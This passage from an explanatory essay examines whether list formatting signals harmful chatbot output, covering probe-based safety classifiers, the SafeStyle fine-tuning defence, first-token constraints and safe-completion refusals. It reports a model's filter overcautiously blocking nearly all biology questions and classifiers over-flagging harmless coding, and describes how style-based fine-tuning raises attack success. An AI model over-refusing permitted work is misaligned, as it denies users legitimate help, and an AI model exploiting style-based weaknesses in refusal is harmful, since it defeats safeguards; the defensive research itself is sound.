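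Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the final system has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that monitors every exchange and adds very little computation because it uses activations the chat model has already computed. If the probe gives an exchange a suspicious score, a separate language model checks it, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

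The system therefore flagged about 5 queries in 10,000, while the hypothetical list detector flagged 4,000 answers in 10,000. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught it, about a fifth of its flags would be correct. The real share of harmful exchanges is unknown. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its low flag rate doesn't apply to harm in general.

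The probe's training deals with a problem that lists make easy to see. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless heading and a harmless first item, but its training label applies to the whole exchange. Teaching the probe that every token in a harmful exchange is harmful would make it suspicious of ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's score over 16 tokens and weight each position *t* by:

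$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, positive if the probe classifies the text as harmful and negative if harmless. A position with a score of −3 gets only 0.25% of the weight of one with a score of 3, so the probe can score a list's opening as harmless without a large penalty and still learn to flag a later item. Averaging also prevents one suspicious word from causing a false alarm.

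Classifiers trained this way could still learn list form as a cue, especially if their harmful examples contain many procedures. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a test of this. They found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but the subject matter could explain that. Giving the system the same harmless laboratory procedure as a paragraph and as numbered steps would show whether layout matters.

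The definition of forbidden content can greatly affect the number of false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules to allow many more harmless uses and then retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to a less capable model fell by about 85%. The rules covered which subjects and uses to allow, not the format of answers.

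Cybersecurity involves the same trade-off. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Harmless and harmful code can look much alike, just as harmless and harmful instructions can.

### Safety examples in the same style

List form may be more useful in training than in detection. Xiao and colleagues designed the SafeStyle defence for models that become less safe when fine-tuned on one style. It adds safety examples in that same style to the training data. They added only 50 safety examples, rewritten as list requests, to a set of 10,000 harmless list requests. Adding more made the model even safer, but it learned the intended style less well.

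They compared SafeStyle with fine-tuning without a defence and with five other methods: using ordinary safety examples, using safety examples paraphrased to resemble the training data, adding safety instructions only when the model was in use, freezing the layers most involved in safety, and limiting changes to the first tokens of replies. The table shows the change in attack success rate for three of these options when harmful requests were in the same style as the training data.

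| Model and style | No defence | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, lists | +26.9 points | +4.4 points | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lists | +28.0 points | −3.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, lists | +7.5 points | −1.1 points | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B, poems | +29.1 points | +8.0 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | +39.4 points | +16.6 points | −1.5 points |
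| Gemma 3 12B, poems | +28.2 points | +19.4 points | −0.6 points |

SafeStyle prevented the increase in every case, but for lists, ordinary safety examples already prevented most of it. Matching the style improved the result by only 0.4 to 5.1 points for lists, compared with 13.2 to 20.0 points for poems. Ordinary safety examples may include requests that resemble those for lists but very few that resemble those for poems. That would fit the earlier explanation of why unusual styles weaken refusal more, but Xiao and colleagues didn't count how many of each the examples contained.

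Another defence limits how much training can change the first tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues, who proposed it, had not tested it on list training. With this limit, list training raised the attack success rate for Llama by only 0.5 points, instead of 28.0. This supports the idea that list training weakens refusal mainly by changing how replies begin. However, the model also learned less from the training. Its win rate against GPT-4o's answers to harmless list requests rose by 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for SafeStyle and 8.6 without a defence. The limit also failed in one case, when Gemma was trained on Shakespearean English and attack success rose by 26.7 points, more than without any defence.

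Real training data mixes many styles. For two public instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, the researchers had GPT-4o find the style patterns and work common word pairs from them into the 50 safety examples. On Dolly, attack success without a defence rose by 29.5 to 41.6 points, depending on the model. With ordinary safety examples, it fell by 1.0 to 5.2 points, and with SafeStyle, it fell by 1.9 to 5.8 points.

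SafeStyle was the safest option for all three models on both datasets, but its advantage over ordinary safety examples on Dolly was less than a point. The main practical lesson for developers is to include some safety examples whenever they fine-tune a model. Matching their style to the training data seems most worthwhile when that data has one dominant and unusual style. The largest of the three models has only 12 billion parameters, so the benefit for current large models is unknown.

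### When safe replies are also lists

The contrast between a numbered answer and a one-line apology depends on models continuing to refuse in one line, but OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages longer refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of reply the model learns from examples: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Both the general guidance and the refusal can easily contain several points.

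The middle category also makes compliance harder to define. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a model may give a broad overview of well-known criminal methods if it doesn't make a crime substantially easier. Such an overview would suit bullet points, even though it neither refuses the request nor gives the help that the policy forbids.

In a comparison where only the safety training differed, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2, and concrete alternatives score 3. The safe replies therefore contained more useful material, some of it probably in lists. But the researchers didn't count lists, and GPT-5's bulleted refusal is only one example.

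Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and uses lists in 80% of its compliant replies.

| How the model refuses | Refusals in list form | Share of lists that are compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly in one line | 10% | 47% |
| Often with alternatives | 60% | 13% |

When a model's refusals are short, seeing a list in its response raises the probability that it complied from 10% to 47%, but only to 13% when its refusals are fuller. The program that counted procedural patterns would have the same problem, because it could count a refusal containing safe steps as an answer.

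List form may also be a weaker sign of how serious a harmful answer is. Among the replies it judged unsafe on a set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, OpenAI rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differed in more than their safety training, but the smaller controlled comparison also showed less severe failures on a broader set of prompts. An unsafe list from a model trained this way may therefore contain less dangerous detail than one from an older model.

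Other developers and researchers are moving in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive. These fuller refusals need not use lists, however. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should decline in prose would preserve some of the old contrast in layout, even when a refusal includes a full explanation. A detector tuned to one model's refusals could therefore perform badly on those of another model or a later version of the same one.
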